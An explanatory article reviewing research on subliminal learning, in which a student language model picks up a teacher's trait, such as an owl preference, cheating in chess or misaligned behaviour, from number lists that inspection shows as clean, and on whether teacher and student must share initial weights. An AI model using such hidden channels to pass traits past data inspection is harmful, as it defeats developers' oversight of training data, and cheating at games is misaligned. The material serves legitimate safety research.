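# Shared Initialization and the Transmission of Traits Between Models Through Unrelated Data

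## How can a trait pass through unrelated data, and what is a shared initialization?

In subliminal learning, one machine-learning model, the student, acquires a behavioural trait from another, the teacher, by training on data that the teacher produced but that has no evident connection with the trait. In the best-known example, a language model with a strong preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025. It matters in practice because developers often build smaller or cheaper models by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and someone who inspected the training data would see nothing wrong with it.

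*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that first study, the preference for owls passed between models made from the same pretrained model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Many researchers concluded that teacher and student have to share an initialization, meaning the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that a model has before a given stage of training. However, researchers use "shared initialization" for two different things.

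### The standard experiment

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities.

The experiment starts with one pretrained model. Researchers first give the trait to a copy of it, called the teacher, most often through a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reuses the first study's prompt, which begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and goes on to ask for answers full of that love. Other researchers fine-tune the teacher, continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*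 (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses fifty sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the chosen animal. Researchers can also add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour towards the trait.

The teacher then continues lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample from its owl teacher. The prompt gives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits, separated by commas, with nothing else in the reply. The completion begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter removes every completion that contains anything but numbers in the right format. Van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 completions from each teacher and kept 10,000 after filtering and sampling.

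Next the researchers take a fresh copy of the pretrained model, without the system prompt, and fine-tune it on the surviving prompts and completions. This copy is the student, and its fine-tuning data contains numbers but no mention of owls. Finally, they ask the student about animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues used fifty phrasings of the question, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and sampled a hundred answers to each.

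The change can be very large. One experiment used politicians in place of animals, with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The student named Donald Trump about 78% of the time after training on the Trump teacher's numbers, compared with about 0.06% after training on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt. The change can also fail to appear or go in the opposite direction. In the same model, students trained on numbers from the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the comparison student did.

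Whatever transmits the trait is hard to detect in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They tested only one animal with a weak classifier, so the lists may still contain a pattern. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the lists must differ somehow, because otherwise training on them would have no effect.

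Measuring the trait in the student also takes some care. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned their animal in short stories and other everyday answers. Models without chat training continue text instead of answering questions, so Tang and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence about favourite animals and measured the probability of the animal's name as the next token.

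### Why the experiment needs a control student

Fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift a model's answers to open-ended questions such as "What is your favorite tree?", according to the LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*. Suppose every Qwen model became fonder of dragons after training on lists of numbers, whichever model generated them. A researcher who compared a student trained on a dragon-loving teacher's numbers only with the original model would then wrongly conclude that the teacher had passed on its preference.

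The remedy is a control student, which goes through the same training on data from a teacher without the trait. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher towards cheating in a chess game against a computer opponent and trained students on its number lists. The untrained model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games and the students in 58.3%. Control students, which trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher or from teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%. Training on numbers had itself slightly reduced cheating, so comparing the students with the untrained model understates the teacher's effect.

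The control matters more when the teacher and student are different models. If a Qwen student trains on numbers from another company's model, its answers may change simply because those numbers look unlike its own. The control student therefore needs numbers that the other company's model generated without the trait. If the teacher got its trait by fine-tuning, researchers also need to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning the teacher on anything would have changed the student. For some of their experiments, Tang and colleagues did this with a placebo teacher fine-tuned on documents that do not mention animals.

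### What the student trains on, and how much of it changes

In the experiment above, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, a method called hard-label distillation. At each position, training raises p_S, the student's probability for the one token that the teacher produced, by reducing the loss −log p_S.

In soft-label distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A common loss sums p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v)) over all tokens v, where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. It is zero only when the two are equal for every token. Suppose the teacher is continuing a list of numbers and gives the digit 7 a probability of 30% and the digit 4 a probability of 28%. Hard-label training gives the student only one sampled token, such as the 7, while soft-label training gives it both probabilities, along with the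 tiny probability of the word "owl".

The extra information in the teacher's probabilities can determine whether a trait passes at all. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network and distilled it on unrelated text. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, while a student trained on the sampled tokens explained none. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour also passed more weakly through sampled text than through full probabilities. In the variant of soft-label training that Tang and colleagues use, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. The data is then "unrelated" in a weaker sense than in the number experiment, because the text can be free of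 animals while the training signal still contains the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

Experiments also differ in how much of the student they allow to change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it as

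W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, B is a tall thin matrix with r columns, A is a short wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Most open-model experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA, and the choice of rank strongly affects how much of a trait passes.

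### Two things called a shared initialization

A language model's training has at least two stages, each with its own starting weights. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by pretraining, which is often followed by chat training. The model that supplies those weights is the base model of any teacher or student fine-tuned from it.

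Two models can share a random start, meaning the same random weights before pretraining, or a base model, meaning the same pretrained weights before fine-tuning.

In small networks without pretraining, a teacher and student can share nothing but their design and their initial random weights. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeats an experiment from the first study in which a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits from scratch. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains only to match some spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. After this training, it classifies digits well above chance.

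In language-model experiments, the teacher and student nearly always share a pretrained base model, not just the random weights from which training began. The term "shared initialization" has been used for both cases. Hadley and Gultepe write that teacher and student "must share the same weight initialization", and offer an explanation of why, but in their experiments each student starts from the same pretrained Gemma or Llama model as its teacher. If a trait passes between such a pair, the result cannot show whether the shared random weights or the shared pretraining made this possible.

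Models with the same base model always share a random start, but models with the same random start can have quite different pretrained weights if they were trained on different text or on the same text in a different order.

A teacher and student with the same base model can still start from slightly different weights. A teacher with a system prompt has exactly the weights the student starts from, whereas a fine-tuned teacher's weights have already changed. With LoRA, the teacher and student share the frozen base model, but the adapter's starting values are random, and van der Weijden and colleagues varied them over five runs for each trait.

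### Degrees of relatedness

The early attempt to pass a trait between GPT-4.1 and Qwen failed, but the two models differ in almost every way, including their random start, training text, architecture (the layout of the network's layers), size and tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens). Researchers can therefore learn little from this failure about which difference mattered. To find out, they need pairs of models that differ in only one respect, and commercial models do not come in such pairs.

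The Pythia models are a family of small open language models with public training data and checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so changing it can change the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. Tang and colleagues used these models together with others from the OLMo family to separate most of the following cases.

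| Teacher and student | What they have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | All pretrained weights | Pythia-160M and a second copy of it |
| Two checkpoints of one run | Random start, and all training up to the earlier checkpoint | Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps and after 143,000 |
| Same random start, different data | Initial weights and architecture; the text differs in order or in content | Pythia-160M and a version with reshuffled data |
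| Different random start, same architecture | Layout and size; the data may or may not match | Two Pythia-160M models with different weight seeds |
| Different size | General design, and often data and tokenizer | Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M |
| Different family | Perhaps some training text and part of the vocabulary | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B |

The rows are not steps on a single scale, since a checkpoint from very early in pretraining may behave less like the finished model than a separately trained model of the same size does. Models of different sizes cannot share a random start, because their weight matrices have different shapes. Differences in vocabulary also limit soft-label distillation between families, because matching probabilities token by token makes sense only for tokens that both models have. Tang and colleagues restricted the loss to the tokens on which the two tokenizers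 agree.

### Necessary, sufficient and strengthening conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of things necessary for human life. Oxygen is not sufficient for human life. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is, on the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. A condition can also be neither and still make the result larger or more frequent. For example, fertiliser can increase a crop's yield, but the crop can grow without it and can fail with it.

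These claims call for different evidence. One sound case of transfer between models with different random starts is enough to refute the claim that a shared random start is necessary, even if the transfer is weak and many other pairs show none. In a sound case, the student beats its controls by more than chance can explain, and the data contain no traces of the trait that a competent reader, human or machine, could detect. Failures are weaker evidence because a pair of unrelated models may show no transfer for other reasons: the learning rate was wrong, the dataset was too small, or that particular student hardly responds to any teacher's numbers.

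A shared initialization is not sufficient for transfer if even one pair of models has it and the trait still fails to pass. Van der Weijden and colleagues report a possible counterexample in Ministral 8B, which showed almost no effect even with itself as teacher. To show that sharing an initialization strengthens transfer, researchers have to compare the amount of transfer across many teacher-student pairs, with the training settings held equal or tuned separately for each pair.

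A shared initialization may also be necessary for transmission in some settings but not in others. Number lists carry little besides the quirks of the model that wrote them, while ordinary sentences can contain hints that an unrelated model would understand, and soft labels provide probabilities that written text does not contain. A claim that transmission requires a shared initialization therefore has to specify the kind of data, the kind of training, and which of the two initializations it means.

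## What happened in the first tests with a different base model, or with the data only in the prompt?

Cloud and colleagues found that students with a different base model from the owl teacher's mostly did not acquire its trait, and neither did models that had its number lists only in their prompts. These results are evidence against the idea that the lists contain an association any language model could pick up, since both groups should then have acquired the trait. Hadley and Gultepe give an example of such an association, in which a cat-loving model writes more nines because of the saying that cats have nine lives.

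### Students with a different base model

When teacher and student were the same model, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026. The summary says the effect "mainly occurs" when the two are the same model. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* gives a stricter limit, reporting that the transfer worked only when the underlying networks were very similar, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model.

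This counts against the nine-lives explanation. The saying presumably appears many times in the training text of both GPT-4.1 and Qwen, so both models should associate nines with cats. If that association were strong enough to change a GPT-4.1 student, it should have had at least some effect on a Qwen student.

However, subliminal learning often fails within a single model too. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues counted only seven successes among the first study's results for eighteen animals. For the other eleven, we could learn very little from a failure with another model's numbers.

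The outcome also depends on the training settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B had not acquired a preference for peacocks after two passes through data from a peacock-loving teacher with the same base model, but had after ten. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher with the same base model. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Someone who had run only the full fine-tuning would have concluded that the preference does not pass even between copies of the same model.

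When a student fails to pick up a trait from a different model's numbers, the result is more convincing if the same student, trained with the same settings, does pick up the trait from the numbers of a teacher that shares its base model. Even then, a different model's numbers may need different settings.

### The exception: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

One pair of differently named models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did pass on preferences. Each developed a stronger preference for an animal after training on numbers that the other had generated while preferring that animal. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues cited a podcast interview with Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI. She said that OpenAI made the full-size GPT-4.1 by further training an existing pretrained model, but pretrained the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano from scratch. She did not name the existing model, but Cloud and colleagues took it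 to be the one GPT-4o was built on.

If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do share a base model, the exception supports the idea that the base model matters. Their later training differed, so teacher and student evidently do not have to be identical. Preferences also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but not between GPT-4.1 and mini or nano, which share its name and release. We would expect this if transfer depended on shared pretrained weights.

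This pattern would also be expected if transfer depended on similarity between the models more generally. Mini and nano are smaller than GPT-4.1 and also have different starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may have much the same architecture and training text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from those of the starting weights.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation. *OpenAI Replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 Family Plus o3 and o4-mini* lists the models' parameter counts, architectures, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outside observers disagree about what the limited public information implies, and some think GPT-4.1 is smaller than GPT-4o, which would make common weights unlikely. It would be circular to infer a common base model from the transfer and then use the pair as evidence that transfer needs one.

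Repeating the experiment is now difficult. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it closed it to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Van der Weijden and colleagues set out to reproduce the first study, but they could no longer fine-tune the GPT-4 models and had to use open models.

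### The same lists in a prompt

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown several English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word. Cloud and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the teacher's trait in this way from its number lists. Hadley and Gultepe report that a model could not identify the trait from the lists through in-context learning, and neither could a separate language model acting as judge. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers "can't tell the difference" better than chance between lists associated with different traits.

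When a Qwen student fails to learn from GPT-4.1's numbers, the lists might still contain a message that only GPT-4.1 can decode. The prompt test can check for this by giving the lists to the same model that wrote them, and that model still does not detect the trait. Sharing a base model is therefore not enough for a student to pick up the trait from the lists, and it also has to train on them.

Training on the lists changes weights that also affect the student's answers about animals. When the lists are only in the prompt, the model would have to detect a pattern in the numbers, and that pattern would then have to influence its answer on an unrelated subject.

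The prompt test also used much less data than the training experiment. The 10,000 lists and their instructions, at roughly a hundred tokens each, come to about a million tokens, several times more than Qwen2.5-7B can process at once. A slight bias in the numbers could add up over thousands of training examples and still be too weak to have an effect in a prompt that contains a fraction of them. The prompt test therefore makes an obvious code very unlikely, but it could have missed a faint one. Hadley and Gultepe accept that the lists may contain meaningful content too weak for these methods to find.

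### Prompting with a single number

Zur and colleagues later found that a number in the prompt can change a model's answer about animals, an effect they call subliminal prompting. Their explanation begins with the output head, the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the head computes their scores from an internal state with only a few thousand dimensions. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

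To find numbers linked to an animal, researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved owls and asked for its favourite animal. The most probable answer was "owl", but they looked further down the list for the most probable number and found tokens such as 087. They then told the model that it loved the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal, and "owl" rose from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers. With "You love the number 23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The method worked for twelve of eighteen animals. Subliminal learning also worked for several of the same animals (bear, cat, penguin) and failed for several of the same ones (bull, dog, lion).

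This result is compatible with the first study's prompt test. Cloud and colleagues gave the model lists as the teacher had written them, in which any one entangled number is rare. Zur and colleagues searched the model's probabilities for the most promising number, then told the model to love that number, in wording taken almost directly from the owl prompt. A model can respond to the second kind of prompt but not to the first. Subliminal prompting shows that numbers can influence answers about animals without any training, so the failure of the lists does not prove that links between numbers and animals are absent.

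Later tests suggest that the links are real in some models but mostly weak. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested 56 animals in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They compared each animal's probability after a "you love" prompt with its probability after an empty prompt. With their best number, 52 animals became more likely when measured by the ratio of the two probabilities, and 41 when measured by the difference. For any single number, a ratio above one is equivalent to a difference above zero, so the two counts must come from different ways of selecting or combining the numbers. The lower count seems the safer guide.

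Chauhan and Shah also compared the chat-trained model with the version before chat training. On the ratio measure, 18 of 20 animals rose in the chat-trained model and only one rose in the earlier version, although the two output heads were almost identical. The output head alone therefore cannot explain the effect. The untuned model may not treat "you love 23" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggested testing a neutral sentence such as "the number is 23", but had not yet done so.

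Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested all short numbers instead of only the best ones. For each of eighteen animals, Velmurugan measured how strongly a preference for the animal raised each number, how strongly a preference for the number raised the animal, and whether the two effects were correlated. The average correlation was 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in the 70B version. It was about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits. A few numbers may still have strong effects, as Zur and colleagues found, but a randomly chosen number is only weakly linked to the animal. Velmurugan adds that these measurements do not identify how traits pass through training.

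There is also reason to doubt that entangled numbers explain subliminal learning. *Was It Owl a Dream*, a LessWrong post about one night's work on Llama-3.2-1B, reports that telling the model to love an animal shifted the scores of most numbers together. For peacocks, the most affected numbers all rose by about 9 points, while for octopuses, even the number with the highest change fell slightly. The "entangled" numbers could therefore be just the upper end of a random spread. The post calls its results inconclusive.

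Two training results are more informative. Blank and colleagues cite a later study in which students still acquired the trait when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. In the first study, shuffling the numbers within each list sharply reduced the transmission, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out. If individual numbers transmitted the preference, their order should hardly matter.

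The same discussion includes a possible example of a link that different models might share. The snowy owl is on plate 121 of a nineteenth-century book of American birds, and one commenter had found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude connected 121 with owls when asked, though only weakly in a recent attempt. A link like this comes from the training text, so it could in principle help a trait pass between unrelated models, while an accidental link in one model's output head probably could not.

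### How "mostly fails" became "requires"

Later papers differ in how confidently they state the conclusion. Tang and colleagues say that the first study's theory and negative results together suggest that a shared initialization may be necessary. Feng and colleagues attribute to the first study the stronger claim that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Blank and colleagues use both a weaker and a stronger version in one introduction, writing that subliminal learning "succeeds primarily" with a shared initialization and, a few lines later, asking why it "requires teacher and student to be the same model".

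The stronger version rested on the language-model failures, a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about students that start from their teacher's weights, and their experiment with digit-classifying networks. The kind of initialization that teacher and student shared differed between the digit classifiers and the language models, but it was easy to read all of this as evidence for a single rule. Chauhan and Shah mix up two experiments when they describe an owl-loving teacher whose student trained only on random noise, since only the digit classifiers trained on noise.

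Hadley and Gultepe conclude "Thus shared initialization is required" from an argument about how networks develop. In their account, a teacher's preference changes its numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and the student needs the same connections to acquire the preference from the numbers. If such connections do not arise naturally from training on similar data, the two networks must start out alike. The conclusion depends on that condition, but two separately trained models might develop some of the same connections because they were trained on similar text. Neither the failure with Qwen nor the prompt test rules this out. Both Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues have since found some transfer through numbers between models with different base models.

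## Why would the starting weights matter?

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. The teacher's weights change as it acquires a trait. If the student then takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the student's change in weights has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's.

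A gradient step changes every weight a little, in the combination that reduces the loss fastest. The inner product of two such changes is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. It is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they are opposed. The inner product of the student's first step and the teacher's update is never negative, so the student may fail to follow the teacher but cannot move against the teacher's update.

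This would explain how a network can learn to recognise digits from random noise. Suppose the teacher's update was a single step that reduced its errors on digits. A small step in a broadly similar direction will also reduce the student's errors on digits, even if that step came from training the student to match the teacher's outputs on noise.

### Deriving the theorem

The derivation is short if the student minimises squared error. The notation is Madl's, except that D stands for the teacher's displacement, meaning its weights after training minus its weights before. For a given input, a₀ denotes the starting network's outputs and a_T the trained teacher's outputs. The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes.

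The student's loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over inputs. Before its first step, the student's outputs are a₀, so gradient descent changes its weights in proportion to

average of Jᵀ(a_T − a₀)

If the teacher's weights have not moved far, its outputs have changed by about JD. Substituting this for a_T − a₀ gives

first update ≈ F D, where F = average of JᵀJ

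The inner product of this update with the teacher's displacement is

D · F D = average of |JD|²

which is an average of squared lengths and cannot be negative. It is zero only if JD is zero on every input, in other words if the teacher's training had no first-order effect on the outputs that the student is matching. Brockers and colleagues argue that this almost never happens with random noise as input.

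The shared starting weights matter because J enters the calculation twice. The teacher's change in weights affects its outputs through J, and the student turns the difference in outputs back into a change in weights through Jᵀ. The result is a square only because both networks have the same J.

Language models train on probabilities instead of squared error, but a similar argument works. Madl replaces JᵀJ with JᵀHJ, where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ and p contains the starting model's probabilities. The inner product is then the average variance of the changes in the tokens' scores under those probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative either. With hard-label distillation, the student gets this update only on average, because sampling each token adds randomness.

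### A network with one weight

A simple example is a network whose input is always 1. It has one hidden weight w, an auxiliary output equal to 2w and a task output equal to w. Training the teacher on the task moves w from 1 to 1.5, which also raises its auxiliary output from 2 to 3.

A student starts at w = 1 and trains only to make its auxiliary output 3. The gradient of its loss is (2 − 3) × 2 = −2. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so w increases. The formula gives the same answer because J is 2, D is 0.5 and F is 4, so FD is 2. If training continues until the auxiliary output reaches 3, w will be 1.5 and the student's task output will equal the teacher's, although the student never trained on the task.

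The step has to be small. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.2. With a learning rate of 1, it jumps to 3, which is further from 1.5 than the starting value of 1.

### Starting from different weights

Now let the student have its own starting weights. Call its Jacobian J_S and the teacher's J_T, and let g be the gap between the two networks' outputs before either of them trained (the teacher's minus the student's). The student's first update is now about the average of J_Sᵀ(g + J_T D), and its inner product with D is

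average of (J_S D) · g + average of (J_S D) · (J_T D)

Either term can be negative. The first depends on a gap that existed before the teacher had the trait. The second multiplies two different vectors, so it is no longer a square.

In the one-weight network, suppose the student again starts at w = 1 but computes its auxiliary output as −2w. Its output is −2 and the target is still 3, so the gradient is (−2 − 3) × (−2) = +10 and w goes down. If training continues, w ends at −1.5, where the auxiliary output matches the target but the task output is −1.5, the negative of the teacher's.

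A different start does not always do this. If the student has the original auxiliary output, 2w, but starts at w = 0.4, its output is 0.8, the gradient is (0.8 − 3) × 2 = −4.4, and w goes up towards 1.5. Here the gap and the teacher's training push the student in the same direction. We cannot tell which case we are in just from knowing that the starts differ.

Two separately initialised networks give largely unrelated outputs on the same noise image, so g is likely to be much larger than the change that a short period of training makes to the teacher. Most of what the student learns at first would then have nothing to do with the trait. A control student's first update contains the same gap, so subtracting it from the student's first update leaves only the average of J_Sᵀ J_T D, but this does not remove the mismatch between the Jacobians.

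Madl measured this kind of overlap in small digit classifiers. When the teacher and student had different random starting weights, the overlap was zero or negative in every direction tested, and the students classified digits no better than chance. Brockers and colleagues show algebraically that the guarantee can fail even when the student and teacher share all their starting weights except those in the layer that produces the auxiliary outputs, if that layer differs enough.

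### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for the student's first update not to oppose the teacher's. Transfer does not require a shared start, as the student at w = 0.4 shows. A student can even acquire the trait while its weights move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Suppose it starts at w = −1 and computes its auxiliary output as −2w and its task output as −w. These outputs are 2 and 1, the same as the teacher's before training. To bring its auxiliary output to 3, the student lowers w to −1.5, and its task output becomes 1.5, the same as the teacher's. In larger networks, many different sets of weights compute the same function, since swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

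The theorem's inequality is undefined for models of different sizes, because D and the student's update have different numbers of entries. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a trait passing between such models, which has to be judged from their behaviour.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect. Madl, who describes it as settling only whether transfer can happen, used the cosine between the first update and D, called coverage, to predict the amount. The amount varied widely between networks in Zhang and Chen's *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy of it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and was trained on images of digits to match only the teacher's digit scores. In a small fully connected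 network, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. In two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, almost none of the confusion transferred. In a simulated quantum network, the figure was 95%.

All of these students started from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the relevant part of D affects the outputs that the student is trained on. If a change in weights alters how the network classifies sandals but not its digit scores, JD is zero for that change and the student cannot learn it from those scores.

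The derivation also assumes that the teacher's weights stayed close to their starting values. Madl checked this on small digit classifiers by comparing the student's first update with FD. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if their directions matched exactly, fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teachers' weights moved farther. Zhang and Chen found that raising the teacher's learning rate at first improved the student, presumably because the teacher had learned more, and then made it worse. They attribute the decline to the teacher's weights moving so far that many different weight changes could produce similar auxiliary outputs, so the student can match those outputs without making the change that matters.

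The theorem is also hard to apply to the experiments with owls and number lists when the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt. The teacher's weights don't change, so D is zero and the theorem is trivially true but uninformative. To apply it, we would have to assume that some small change in weights could have affected the teacher's outputs in roughly the same way as the prompt.

The other problem is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in weights. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. Take a network with two weights and one output, with J = (3, 1) and D = (1, −2). Plain gradient descent moves the student in the direction (3, 1),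 whose inner product with D is 3 − 2 = 1. Adam's first step moves it in the direction (1, 1), whose inner product with D is 1 − 2 = −1, so the guarantee does not carry over to Adam.

In practice, the Adam optimiser seems to help transmit traits. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on number lists. Stochastic gradient descent, the plain method applied to small batches of data, reached a loss about as low as Adam's but did not transmit the trait, while Adam transmitted it reliably. Madl's results in small networks held up using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent steps, so the difference may be specific to language models. Subliminal learning in language models therefore failed under an optimiser close to the one in the theorem and worked under one the theorem does not cover, so I would not rely on the theorem alone to explain it.

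### From one step to many

After its first step, the student no longer has the teacher's starting weights, so the theorem does not apply to the next step. Brockers and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that every step brings the student closer to the teacher, but a one-step result does not support that claim. Whether the alignment lasts has to be tested by experiment.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured gradient alignment in the first study's digit experiment, with three spare (auxiliary) outputs and 60,000 noise images. At each of the student's roughly 300 training steps, they compared the gradient of its training loss with the gradient of its error on real digits, both computed at the student's current weights. If the inner product of these gradients is positive, a small gradient step that reduces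 the training loss also reduces the error on digits.

Over 100 runs, the inner product was positive on about 78% of steps. The gradients were still almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, or an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as this network has weights (about 270,000) would typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in magnitude, negative as often as positive. The gradients' slight alignment was enough for the students to average 55% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

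To test whether the alignment caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it by subtracting the part of the training gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two had a positive inner product. The students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the alignment matters. However, the intervention removed only the part of each step that helped with digits and left any part that hurt, so it would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat even if other processes had also contributed to the learning.

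Temporarily weakening the alignment had much less effect. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original outputs and gradually relaxes the penalty. This reduced the alignment in the first of five passes through the data, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and the students still reached 49%.

These experiments had no students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared shared and different starting weights in a similar network with one hidden layer. When the student shared the teacher's starting weights, its training steps were noisy but on the whole moved its digit scores in the right direction, and it reached 75.2% accuracy. When the starting weights differed, the average movement was close to zero throughout training, and accuracy was 9.5%.

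Li and colleagues also suggest why a weak alignment can last. They split the effect of each student step into three parts. The first has the same squared form as in the theorem, so it cannot oppose the teacher's learning direction. The second comes from the drift of the networks' Jacobians during training, and the third from the teacher's other training examples. If the second and third parts average to zero over many steps, the first will accumulate. Li and colleagues assume this averaging without proving it, although the measured trajectories are consistent with it.

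They conclude that transfer strictly requires a shared initialization, but their experiment supports this only for the kind of student they trained. Brockers and colleagues had already obtained transfer between networks with unrelated hidden layers by giving them the same output layers.

### What might a shared start provide?

The theorem treats all weights alike and does not identify what in particular the teacher and student need to share. Hadley and Gultepe think they need to share the accidental, meaningless connections in a model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. If number lists transmit a preference through meaningful associations, the noise should obscure those associations and weaken the effect. Instead, the change in the students' preferences became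 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

This makes it more plausible that accidental structure carries the trait. It is less informative about whether the teacher and student have to share that structure, since they had identical noise in every run. A natural next comparison would give the two different noise of the same strength. If Hadley and Gultepe are right, the boost should disappear.

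A more speculative idea draws on the lottery-ticket hypothesis, from research on making networks smaller. It holds that a large random network contains much smaller subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Different random starts contain different tickets. One conjecture is that in subliminal learning, a teacher acquires its trait mainly through changes to the weights in one such ticket. A student with the same start has the same ticket, so training it to imitate the teacher would change the same weights. In a student with a different start, the weights in those positions would have no special role, so changing them would not produce the trait.

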